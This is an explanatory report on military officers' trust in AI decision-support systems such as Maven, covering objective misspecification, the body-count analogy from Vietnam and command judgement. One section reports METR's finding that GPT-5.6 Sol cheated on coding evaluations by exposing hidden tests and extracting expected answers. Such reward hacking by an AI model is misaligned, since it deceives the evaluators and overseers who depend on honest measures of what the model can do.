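# Why officers trust or distrust machine advice in military decision-making

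## What machines recommend to commanders, and what trusting them means

A military decision-support system is software that gives a commander or staff information, rankings or proposed actions and leaves the decision to a human. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches how one might work in a headquarters. The software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for a plan that uses only the forces already on station, and the new plan relies on a munition with a larger blast radius.

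Suppose the staff now gives the commander a machine-ranked list of courses of action (candidate plans), and she dislikes the top one, which is to strike immediately with the larger munition. The second plan is to wait an hour for a smaller munition and risk losing the target. The list doesn't show why the immediate strike ranked higher. The data may include something about the target's movements that she missed, or the scoring may give less weight to the people next door than she does. If she overrides the machine (acts against its recommendation), she may spare those people, or she may let the target escape without any benefit.

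### How a machine arrives at a recommendation

How she should interpret the ranking depends largely on how the software produced it. The easiest method to picture is search, in which the program scores the available options and ranks them from highest to lowest. It needs a list of possible actions, the limits on them (fuel, range, time) and an objective, which is the quantity or goal its designers built or trained it to maximise. Software that pairs weapons with targets does this kind of work. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes an "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" that proposes which weapons platform and munition should go to each target.

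A statistical forecast, by contrast, estimates what will happen or what an object is. It relies mainly on a large stock of past cases with known answers, from which the program learns to link what it can observe to what it must guess. The models that spot vehicles in drone video, for example, learned from millions of labelled images and are limited by what those images cover. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. It also distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. Predicting where a shell will land is an example of the first kind, and predicting whether the garrison will surrender afterwards is an example of the second.

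Software can rank whole plans by joining a forecast to a search. The score of a plan is then the probability of each outcome under that plan, multiplied by the worth of that outcome, and added up over all the outcomes. The probabilities are prediction. The worths are judgement, which decides how much each outcome matters. An invented example shows how much can ride on the judgement:

- Plan A takes a river crossing with probability 0.8 and costs 200 casualties.
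- Plan B takes it with probability 0.6 and costs 50.

If the objective values the crossing at 1,000 points and subtracts one point per casualty, A scores 600 and B scores 550, so A ranks first. If it subtracts two points per casualty, A scores 400 and B scores 500, so B ranks first even though the forecasts haven't changed. A commander who prefers B may therefore accept all of the machine's predictions and disagree only with the weight given to casualties.

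Large language models are AI systems trained on text such as web pages, books and code. They can answer questions, draft plans and play a role in a simulated crisis, drawing on their training, the user's written request and any documents the user supplies. They respond in prose, and may make a strong case for a course of action without giving any score or probability that an officer could check. CSET cautions that such models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications, so the reasons a model gives for a recommendation are weak evidence of how it produced that recommendation.

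One system may well use all of these. A vision model might find the vehicle, a ranking algorithm choose the weapon and a language model write up the option, so there is no single answer to whether "the machine" is reliable.

### Why a campaign is harder than an aircraft

Military writers distinguish three levels of war. The tactical level covers single engagements, the operational level covers campaigns, and the strategic level covers the use of force for political ends. Machine advice is generally harder to check at higher levels.

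Identifying an aircraft is a tactical task with many earlier examples and a factual right answer, which somebody can often establish soon afterwards. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, makes this point about enemy vehicles. An operator may be unsure of a particular identification in the moment, but can in principle verify it and retrain the model if it was faulty. Repeated checks give the machine a track record.

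Campaign plans are hard to judge from experience. Data about combat and war are limited, as CSET notes, so machines and human planners alike have few precedents to learn from. Feedback is slow, since a campaign may take months to succeed or fail. The outcome is also weak evidence of a plan's quality. Pfaff, who directs strategic research at the US Army War College, observes that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, while a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. He borrows a distinction from John Kay and Mervyn King between "puzzles", which have a right answer that more data can often bring closer, and "mysteries", which have no objectively correct solution. He counts enemy intent as a mystery.

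Everyone in an air-defence post agrees that mistaking an airliner for a bomber is bad, but in a crisis, ministers and generals may disagree about whether they most want to hold a strait, reassure an ally or avoid escalation (an increase in the violence or scope of the conflict). Software cannot rank options by score until somebody has decided how to trade these goals off against each other. If nobody does so openly, whoever wrote the software's objective has made that decision for the ministers and generals.

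The levels are only a rough guide. How much fuel an armoured division will burn in a week is an operational question, and mostly a puzzle that data can solve. Whether the man on the roof means to shoot is clearly a tactical question, but it can't be answered from a database.

### The systems in use in 2026

The Maven Smart System is the best documented of the American systems. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first to search drone video for things that tired analysts might miss. The software company Palantir is the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the fullest public account of how it works. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models scan live satellite and drone feeds and draw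 a yellow box around each potential target. When the user selects a target, the system shows which aircraft or other weapons are nearby. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen. The system also uses language models, and a former technology chief of the programme said that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action.

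Use of the Maven Smart System has grown very quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes one Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, and another who said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the war with Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. These figures measure speed, scale and staffing, but not how many of the 13,000 targets were the right ones.

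Analysts review and validate the labels that Maven's vision models produce, and Palantir has said publicly that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to the Reuters story in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). It is less clear how much analysts can review. The head of the US agency for satellite intelligence claims that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. If a cell of 20 had to review them all, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. That figure is calculated from two separate claims and is not an observed working pace, but it gives a sense of the time pressure.

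Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, comes closer to the scene at the start of this report. An "agent" is software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The department states that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents are meant to recommend courses of action, with military decision-making and predictive targeting among the first uses. Both sources describe intentions at launch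 and are not evidence that the options are good.

GenAI.mil is a secure portal through which military and civilian staff use commercial language models. It has expanded beyond Google's Gemini to versions of ChatGPT and Grok, with access for 3 million people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). By late September a top official was claiming more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Much of the work is paperwork, but some of it is closer to advice. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress as the Pentagon's chief AI officer that staff had built agents on the platform for tasks such as guidance on the law of armed conflict. He said that the platform then, in May, had over 1.2 million users and had trained more than 30,000 people, or about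 one for every forty users. Users decide what to do with the answers, and in most cases nobody else will know that a machine was involved.

So the formal position everywhere is that the machine recommends and a person decides. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) wants officers to treat AI agents as subordinates, but insists that the commander must own every authority and risk because software cannot answer for what it does. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the formal position overstates the human's role. They argue that by the time someone authorises force, the system has already shaped the choice by selecting which options appear. They also point out that the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not the systems that advise on using them.

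### Trust, and four ways it can turn out

Trust in this setting means reliance under risk. A commander who reads a recommendation and then does exactly what she would have done anyway has not trusted it, even if she says in a survey that she did. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, finds that most definitions of trust involve vulnerability, meaning that something could go wrong. The paper defines trusting an AI as holding certain expectations about its performance, without requiring it to have motives. Some philosophers would not use the word "trust" for machines, since software has no goodwill and cannot betray anyone.

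An armed force should want its officers to have calibrated trust, which means relying on a machine as much as its reliability at the task in hand warrants. An officer might rightly rely on Maven to count trucks but give little weight to its predictions of what the enemy will do with them. Each recommendation has four possible outcomes.

| | Commander follows the advice | Commander rejects the advice |
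|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Right advice followed: the machine helps | Right advice rejected: the error typical of algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong advice followed: the error typical of automation bias | Wrong advice rejected: the override helps |

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is as good as or better than the alternative. Both are habits, so a single mistake does not establish either. If a machine is right nine times in ten, an officer with perfectly calibrated trust will still sometimes follow wrong advice. Advice about an aircraft is right if it is correct, but advice about a campaign plan can only be right in the sense of being the better choice given what people knew at the time, for the reasons Pfaff gives. It may therefore be impossible to say afterwards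 how to classify the decision.

Neither always deferring to a machine nor always overriding it is a safe rule, as a simple example shows. If a machine is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and an officer is right 70% of the time, with independent errors, they will disagree in 38% of cases. The machine will be right in about 63% of those disagreements and the officer in the other 37%. Always deferring would therefore give her 80% correct answers, and always overriding would give her 70%. If she could tell which disagreements she was right about, she would reach 94%, but these figures don't show how she could learn to do that.

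The same officer can have both biases. She may accept a machine's vehicle identifications without checking them, then dismiss a machine's campaign plan later that day without finishing it. A single habit can produce both. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that operators more readily accept outputs that fit their prior expectations. An officer who does this will follow the machine when it repeats her own mistakes and reject it when it could have corrected them.

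People who argue about machine advice in war tend to disagree about three things at once. The first is whether officers refuse the advice, obey it or, as experiments on military personnel suggest, trust it under some conditions and not others. The second is how good the advice is, especially above the tactical level, where much of the evidence has to come from planning trials and from wargames, which are simulated conflicts in which people or machines make decisions for the opposing sides. The third is whether an officer who dislikes a recommendation can tell, before the result is known, if she or the machine is wrong.

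## The view that a machine optimises only for winning

A machine's plan may serve the wrong objective even when its forecasts are sound. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day control the button in a nuclear war. He argued that they could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough wars to train a machine would probably wipe out humanity first, and because weapons would change faster than anyone could gather experience of them. Programmers would therefore have to train the machines on war games, much as commanders and staffs learn strategy.

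The draughts (checkers) programs of Wiener's day show what such training involves. A simple program gives numerical weights to features such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, then plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit the ones it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a program could beat the person who wrote it. Training can change almost everything about how the program plays, except what counts as a win, which the rules of draughts fix in advance. In a war game, somebody has to write the rules that define a win. Wiener warned that if those rules don't match what the country wants, the machine may well find a policy that secures "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including the nation's survival.

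He also gave a civilian example. A bottle factory run for maximum productivity may perform perfectly by that measure and still bankrupt its owner, who finds a huge stock of unsaleable bottles and learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The argument also depends on victory not being what a country ultimately wants. Its defenders can call here on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*. In the older translation on Bibliomania, war is "an instrument of policy" and "must measure with its scale". A government fights to keep a province or protect an ally, and a victory is worth only what it contributes to such ends. If it brings a nuclear-armed neighbour into the war, it may be worth less than a truce. (Clausewitz's faith in the commander's intuition supports a different objection to machines.)

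Better software may make the problem worse. The machine will give up any amount of what its objective leaves out for the smallest gain in the chance of winning. This can do harm when plans differ in their side effects. In war, the moves that help most to win quickly, such as destroying the enemy's command posts, may also be the ones most likely to alarm other powers. A strong program that searches millions of plans could easily find several ruinous ones that a weak program comparing five staff plans might never come across, and it will rank them first if they win slightly more often.

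Wiener warned about machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in. A decision-support system only proposes actions, so a commander who has an afternoon to study a plan is in a much better position, provided she can see what the ranking left out. If she has about a minute for each recommendation, as the boldest claims about Maven would imply, she is closer to the case Wiener feared.

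### Three plans and the cost of a wider war

Suppose a machine proposes three plans for retaking an island. Each has some chance of winning and some chance of widening the war by drawing in another power. Winning is worth 100 points, and a wider war carries a penalty. A plan's score is 100 times its chance of winning, minus the penalty times its chance of widening the war. The table gives the scores for four penalties. All figures are illustrative.

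| Plan | Chance of winning | Chance of a wider war | Score at cost 0 | Score at cost 40 | Score at cost 400 | Score at cost 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 90 | 78 | -30 | -135 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 80 | 78 | 60 | 42.5 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.01 | 50 | 49.6 | 46 | 42.5 |

A is best if the plans are scored on winning alone. If a wider war carries a penalty of 400 points, B is best, and A is worse than leaving the island alone (assuming that doing nothing scores zero). Of the three plans, A is best for a government that sets the penalty below 40 points, which means it thinks a wider war is less than 0.4 times as bad as winning is good. C is best above 750 points, or 7.5 times, and B is best in between. If the penalty is above 5,000 points, even C scores less than zero, and the best course is not to fight. A nuclear war could easily be more than fifty times as bad as regaining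 an island is good, but a machine that ranks only these three plans cannot recommend staying out.

Records of past wars might help to estimate how often an attack like A draws in a neighbour, or how many people die when it does, but no data can determine how many deaths the island is worth. Past decisions might show what earlier governments were willing to accept, but the present government is free to disagree with them.

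The ranking also depends on the forecasts. If widening the war counts as a loss of 400 points, B beats C by 14 points. The two would tie if B's chance of widening the war were 8.5% instead of 5%. With so few precedents, probably no one could estimate such a chance to within three or four percentage points. An officer who is satisfied with the figure of 400 may therefore still have reason to doubt the ranking.

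### Prediction, judgement and the commander's job

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) based a general account of military AI on the difference between prediction and judgement. In the island example, the probabilities are prediction, and how bad a wider war would be is judgement. The paper's main claim is that AI makes prediction cheaper and so raises the value of good data and clear judgement. The reasoning comes from economics, where a fall in the price of one good makes the goods people use with it more valuable, as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.

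In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) describe judgement in war as setting both the objectives and the limits, such as the rules of engagement, which requires more of a commander than choosing from a list. "Retake the island" is an adequate order for an experienced subordinate, who can guess that his superiors don't want a world war over it. Software that ranks plans by score also needs a figure for the acceptable risk. Political leaders may have good reasons to avoid giving one. Two allies can agree to retake an island while disagreeing about how much danger it justifies, and a precise figure would expose their disagreement.

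It also matters where in the organisation people make these judgements. If a general can specify in advance what to do in each situation, a single judgement at headquarters can govern thousands of machine decisions, and command becomes more centralised. If situations vary too much for that, every prediction needs a fresh judgement from someone on the scene. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to be common in war. Junior personnel would then have the difficult job of assessing whether the data behind a prediction are reliable and whether acting on it serves the political aim.

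None of this justifies rejecting machine advice in general. Goldfarb and Lindsay see logistics and administration as good candidates for automation, because data are plentiful and goals are clear. They consider automation risky when the goal is clear but the data are poor, and give targeting errors as the example. For intelligence and planning, which have plenty of data but require difficult judgements, they want machines to support people who guide and audit them. They give humans the outright advantage only in strategy and command, where the data are sparse and the judgements hard. On this view, an officer would be wrong to reject a machine's fuel estimate because "machines don't understand politics".

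Pfaff (2026), writing from inside the US Army in *Fighting with Data*, describes a similar division of labour. As machines take over more of the sorting and correlating of data, he expects staffs to spend less effort assembling a picture of the battlefield and more on interpreting it, judging risks and deciding how to act. But he warns that because operators can't verify a machine's course of action in advance, they tend to judge it by how well it matches their experience, which may reinforce their biases. Even without knowing how the campaign will end, an officer can at least ask what the software was maximising.

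Prediction and judgement may not always be separable. Lindsay, quoted by Georgia Tech, asks when judgement will be automated and whether some components of it can't be. A machine could use a commander's past choices to predict how much risk she would accept in a new situation. That prediction of her judgement might be good for routine decisions. It would be least reliable in a crisis unlike any she had faced before, because her past choices would provide little relevant evidence and she might not yet know how much risk she would accept.

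### A score that parted from the task

In a software test, a machine improved its score without doing the intended work. The research group METR (2026) published the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, in June 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as a set of over 100 coding tasks that take humans between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

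GPT-5.6 Sol often broke the rules. In one case its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark the work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR counts such behaviour as cheating, and found more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup.

When METR marked the cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. When it marked them as successes, the figure rose to over 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. All three figures come from the same work by the model, scored differently. METR does not consider any of them a robust measure of what the model can do.

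Training a military planner in a simulator carries a similar risk. Suppose the simulator doesn't model how a neutral neighbour would react to troops on its border. A plan that sends a division along that border will look free of risk, and a machine that searches enough plans may well find it. METR's result is only indirect evidence for this, because its tasks were about software and it believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. METR could also detect cheating by examining what the model had done, whereas a flaw in a campaign simulator might go unnoticed until the division had reached the border.

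### Putting the costs into the objective

One reply to Wiener is that designers need not build a machine that scores victory alone. In the island example, adding one term was enough to move B to the top. Designers can add terms for casualties, civilian harm, ammunition or the alarm of allies, and can forbid some actions outright. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) defines an aligned military system as one whose behaviour fits its commanders' goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement, and proposes withholding a system from use until testing has satisfied commanders that it is aligned. This answers the crude version of the argument, since an officer who complains that a machine optimises only for winning is wrong if its objective includes a heavy penalty for escalation.

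But someone has to choose the number for a limit, just as for a penalty. If the rule is to choose the plan most likely to win among those with no more than a 10% chance of a wider war, the machine picks B. With a limit of 3% it picks C, and with a limit of 30% it picks A. The machine also ignores differences in risk below the limit. Suppose a fourth plan, D, has an 81% chance of winning and a 9% chance of a wider war. Under the 10% rule, D outranks B, although it nearly doubles the risk of a wider war for one extra percentage point in the chance of winning. With a penalty of 400 for a wider war, D would score only 45 against B's 60. Combining the limit with the penalty solves this problem, but someone then has to choose both numbers.

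Some of what a government wants is also difficult to put in a formula. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that objective functions are always proxies for the true objective. It discusses software that predicts where crime is most likely, using data that heavily reflect where the police have patrolled. A military objective could have the same weakness. "Keep the ally's confidence" might be measured by the number of friendly statements from the ally's ministers, but they may remain friendly in public until the day they close their airbases. Maven's users can compare options by time, distance and fuel, which are useful measures but don't capture political harm.

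Testing can catch some of these failures, though *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* accepts that complete assurance is arguably impossible for a system in an open-ended environment. So the reply leaves the officer with a narrower complaint than Wiener's. She can fairly object that nobody has told her what is in the machine's objective or who chose the weights, but not that it has an objective at all. Disclosing this information would meet her objection, and the software could stay in use.

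### Language models have no victory score

Wiener's argument fits a draughts program better than it fits a language model. Diplomats, lawyers, historians and generals wrote some of the text that a language model is trained on, and its developers then adjust its answers to suit its users. Neither step trains it to maximise the chance of winning a war. If it recommends restraint, it may be drawing on the many texts that argue for restraint.

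The experiment in *The Prompt War* (July 2025) gives some support to this reply. It asked a model whether to launch a military intervention in 640 invented situations, 100 times each, and varied the details to estimate how much each one affected the decision. High domestic support and a high probability of success had the largest effects. Domestic support is a political consideration, so the model was not optimising only for military victory. The costs of intervening mattered less, and their influence depended on the other factors.

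A defence minister might find that order of priorities alarming or perfectly sensible, but nobody in her ministry chose it. With a scoring program, she could ask for the cost assigned to a wider war and have somebody change it. With a language model there is no such figure to look up, and *The Prompt War* needed thousands of runs to recover even a rough ordering. Its findings concern the decision to intervene, in short written scenarios, and may not carry over to newer models or to a staff's detailed plans. (Whether language models tend towards escalation in simulated crises is a further question for the evidence from wargames.)

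Language models can also chase scores. METR caught one, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploiting the test. A military system may also combine a language model with an older ranking algorithm, in which case the model may write a balanced and thoughtful case for a plan that ranked first on speed alone. "Only for winning" is therefore wrong for these systems, but the officer knows even less about what the advice favours than she would with a simple score.

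### People chase bad measures too

Human headquarters have pursued the wrong objective without AI. The standard example is the body count in Vietnam, the American tally of enemy soldiers killed. US forces had used body counts in Korea as early as 1951, according to Guernica's *Anything That Moves*. Under Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, the body count became what his assistant secretary Alain Enthoven called "the measure of success".

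Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, argues that the American command in Saigon failed more because it misjudged the enemy than because it trusted a false body count, as the familiar story has it. Its commander, William Westmoreland, hoped to kill North Vietnamese soldiers faster than Hanoi could replace them. But the US military vastly underestimated how many losses Hanoi would accept and how far it could control those losses by refusing battle. Westmoreland's headquarters collected over 180 metrics, and he knew that the body count had limitations. Askonas judges that the overall estimate of enemy deaths was probably within 15 or 20% of the truth, partly because many of the deaths came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more careful than in small patrols.

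The worst damage happened in the field, where superiors judged officers by the body count. Command tours generally lasted six or twelve months, so an officer had time to kill many people but not to build support for the government in a rural district. In Operation Speedy Express, Major General Julian Ewell's division reported 10,899 enemy dead and recovered 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. Guerrillas may have carried some weapons away, but the gap suggests that many of the dead were not armed fighters.

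According to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, the retired general and scholar Douglas Kinnard sent a 60-item survey to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam. Nearly two-thirds said that the body count was "often inflated", according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, and one wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing their posts. This is compatible with Askonas's view of the overall total, since he places the inflation mainly in the reports of small units.

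*Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) separates a measure's value as information from its effect as an incentive, which helps explain how a fairly accurate number could do so much harm. A measure is good information if it stays close to real success, and a good incentive if the actions that raise it also raise real success by a similar amount. A raid that kills ten guerrillas but turns a village against the government adds ten to the body count and may set back the war. The same distinction applies to software. A score may track success quite well across the plans that a staff normally writes, but not across the unusual plans that a machine finds by maximising the score.

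Vietnam therefore weakens the argument as a reason to prefer human planners. A machine with an imperfect objective should be compared with a staff that has imperfect measures and careers to protect. A machine has no career to advance by inflating body counts. If it is trained on reports from officers who inflated theirs, however, it will reproduce the inflation, even if nobody meant to corrupt its training data.

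The history also suggests that adding more terms to the objective may not solve the problem. The headquarters in Saigon had over 180 measures, and mainframe computers processed them day and night. Askonas argues that nobody could make sense of the result because there was no clear strategy for deciding which measures mattered most. A machine with 180 terms in its objective would have to weight each one, so it would produce a tidy ranking even if nobody had settled on a strategy.

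People inside an organisation can at least object to the measure it uses. Officials responsible for pacification, the effort to win over the countryside, were furious about Speedy Express, which undid years of their work. They didn't prevail, and Westmoreland's successor, Creighton Abrams, promoted Ewell to a higher command. If software had recommended the same operation because of its expected body count, the pacification officials would still have had to raise the objection, and they could have done so only if they knew what the software was counting.

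## The view that war escapes calculation and a commander must answer for the decision

Many officers would object to a machine's advice even if the software counted the right things and the government had settled how much each of them matters. They tend to treat two objections as one. The first is that command takes an ability that machines lack. The second is that whoever orders an attack has to answer for it, and she can't do that without having reasons for it. Each objection can hold without the other. A machine might plan better than any general and still leave nobody able to justify the plan, while a general might take full responsibility for a hopeless plan.

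### Friction and coup d'oeil

Plans that look easy on paper go wrong in the field because of what Clausewitz, in *On War*, called friction, the build-up of small difficulties that nobody can list in advance. He compared it to the troubles of a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of his journey before night, but finds no fresh horses, hilly country and bad roads, and arrives late at a miserable inn. Friction is worse in an army because an army consists of individuals, and even the least important man in a battalion can hold up the rest. Rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, and fog keeps a report from reaching the general.

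Clausewitz thought that officers learn about friction only by going to war, not from theory. On this view, software has only theory to work from, because it has no experience of war. If it has records of ten thousand marches, it could probably forecast the average delay better than most colonels, but it would have more trouble predicting which battalion will be late tomorrow and whether the delay will matter.

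Clausewitz estimated that three-quarters of the things on which a commander must base his actions are hidden in uncertainty. New information often makes matters worse. It arrives in pieces, each of which casts some doubt on the plan without being enough to overturn it, and the commander has to decide before the rest comes in. Commanders handle this uncertainty with what Clausewitz called *coup d'oeil* (French for "glance"), the trained ability to grasp a situation at once. He described it as "the rapid discovery of a truth" that an ordinary mind would miss, or would find only after long study. His example is recognizing the right point of attack.

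He saw nothing magical in the talent. He conceded that a mediocre officer may occasionally hit on the truth, so he judged military genius by average results. An army could apply the same test to software. A machine that found the right point of attack more often than generals do would pass, whatever was or wasn't happening inside it.

Soldiers disagree about how far war resists calculation. The systematic review *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* contrasts Clausewitz, who saw tactics as closer to an art, with the Swiss officer Antoine-Henri Jomini, whose more probabilistic approach leaned towards science. It places American doctrine nearer to Jomini and German doctrine nearer to Clausewitz, so an officer's doubts about a machine's plan may depend partly on where she trained.

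### Few examples and an enemy who reacts

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, restates the old objection in terms of what machine learning needs. He argues that commercial AI owes much of its success to orderly institutions, which supply shared data standards, enforceable agreements and settled expectations about what people want, and that war undermines all of these. He compares war with each of eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell had drawn up for tasks that suit machine learning.

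| Machine learning suits a task when | Lindsay's assessment of war |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs are well defined | Rarely true, since hundreds of factors interact |
| Many past examples exist | Wars have too many unique features, though ranges and exercises supply data for some tactical tasks |
| Goals are measurable and feedback is clear | Goals are ambiguous, disputed and changing |
| The task needs no long reasoning from background knowledge or common sense | Most command decisions depend on both |
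| Nobody needs a detailed explanation | Commanders press their staffs for reasons, and courts martial may investigate |
| Some error is tolerable | Often true, but less so in nuclear operations or a hostage rescue |
| The pattern to learn changes slowly | Change is constant, even on the static fronts of the First World War |
| The task needs no dexterity or mobility | War is physically demanding, even for staffs |

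Lindsay finds it ironic that enthusiasts expect AI to speed up war, because the faster war changes, the sooner a machine's training becomes outdated.

The table's row about background knowledge is out of date, because language models now draw on vast general knowledge to work through coding tasks that take people hours. Lindsay also accepts that every war has some order, since geography, shared infrastructure and custom constrain both sides. He expects military AI to work where an organisation has built stable routines around a well-defined problem. His table is therefore a stronger argument against using a machine to plan a campaign than against using one to estimate fuel needs.

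More data would help with several of these conditions, but not with an enemy who wants to deceive. Lindsay recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from a panel advising on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project to shoot down ballistic missiles. Parnas pointed out that programmers have to assume things about the targets when they write software to aim weapons, and that the enemy can change some of those things on the day of battle. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions beforehand. People normally make military software reliable by repairing it in the field, as Parnas illustrated with the debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs. His argument is weaker for advice that a commander has time to check than for fully automatic defence.

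Machine predictions also get worse when somebody has manipulated the data. Johnson (2022) makes this point in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, a critique of automating the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the American strategist John Boyd described. If an enemy learns that the software treats bridging equipment as a sign of a river crossing, he can park his bridges beside a river he doesn't intend to cross. The sensors will detect the bridges accurately, and the software will become more confident in a wrong forecast. People fall for such tricks too. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to persuade German staffs that the main landing would come near Calais.

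### Could more data ever be enough?

Hunter and Bowen make the strongest version of this argument in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023). They hold that more data or computing power would not make a machine fit for command, because war requires abduction and machine learning can only perform induction. Induction means generalising from past cases. If the last nine columns that halted at this crossroads were refuelling, this one probably is too. Abduction means looking for the explanation that would best account for a puzzling fact, even if nothing like it has happened before. An officer reasoning this way might suspect that the column has halted because its commander wants the drone overhead to see it. A CIA article, *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), describes abduction as the most common kind of inference in intelligence work.

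Their conclusion seems too strong, because human staffs also rely heavily on induction. In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, warns against overreliance on metrics and algorithms and stresses that inductive conclusions are never certain. He still counts the analysis of an enemy's recent operations among the foundations of military intelligence. A language model asked about the halted column will also readily list explanations, including that the halt was staged for the drone. One can deny that this is real abduction, but a commander mainly needs to know whether the right explanation is on the list and near the top, which she can't learn from a definition of abduction.

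Hunter and Bowen have stronger evidence in a case they cite from 2023, when Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a leading program at the board game Go in 14 games out of 15. He slowly encircled a large group of the program's stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere. A decent human player would have noticed the encirclement, but the program had learned from an enormous number of games in which its opponents had not played like that. The critics predict much the same kind of failure in war. However, another computer program first found the weakness by probing for one, and Pelrine then learned to exploit it unaided. A hostile army with a copy of a planning system could search it for weaknesses in the same way, and so could the system's owners before they relied on it.

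If every headquarters in an alliance used the same model, they would all share its blind spots. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "algorithmic monoculture". They fear that common systems will remove the variety of thinking that lets someone notice when the enemy does something new.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also worry that commanders who rely on machines will lose the chance to develop their own judgment. Officers acquire coup d'oeil by repeatedly making decisions under uncertainty. A captain who accepts a machine's plans for ten years misses that practice and has little experience to rely on when the enemy jams the network. This loss would matter even if the machine's advice were better than her own judgment on every ordinary day. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat therefore want military academies to train officers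 to contest machine outputs, and want forces to keep a way of working without the software. Their argument assumes that officers would learn from the practice they miss.

### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman had spent their careers on opposite sides of the debate over whether to trust intuition, and they worked out an answer together. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single course of action, imagined carrying it out, and acted if it seemed to work. Researchers later found the same pattern in military command. Kahneman had learned to distrust intuition in the Israeli army in the 1950s, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he went on feeling just as sure.

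Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. A nurse who senses that a baby is ill has seen the signs before, even if she can't name them. Such skill develops under two conditions:

- The environment contains valid cues, meaning stable links between what people can observe and what happens next.
- People get prolonged practice, with feedback that is fast and unambiguous.

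Larrick and Feiler give much the same requirements in *Expertise in Decision Making*. Confidence is a poor guide, because a hunch without skill behind it feels the same as a good one.

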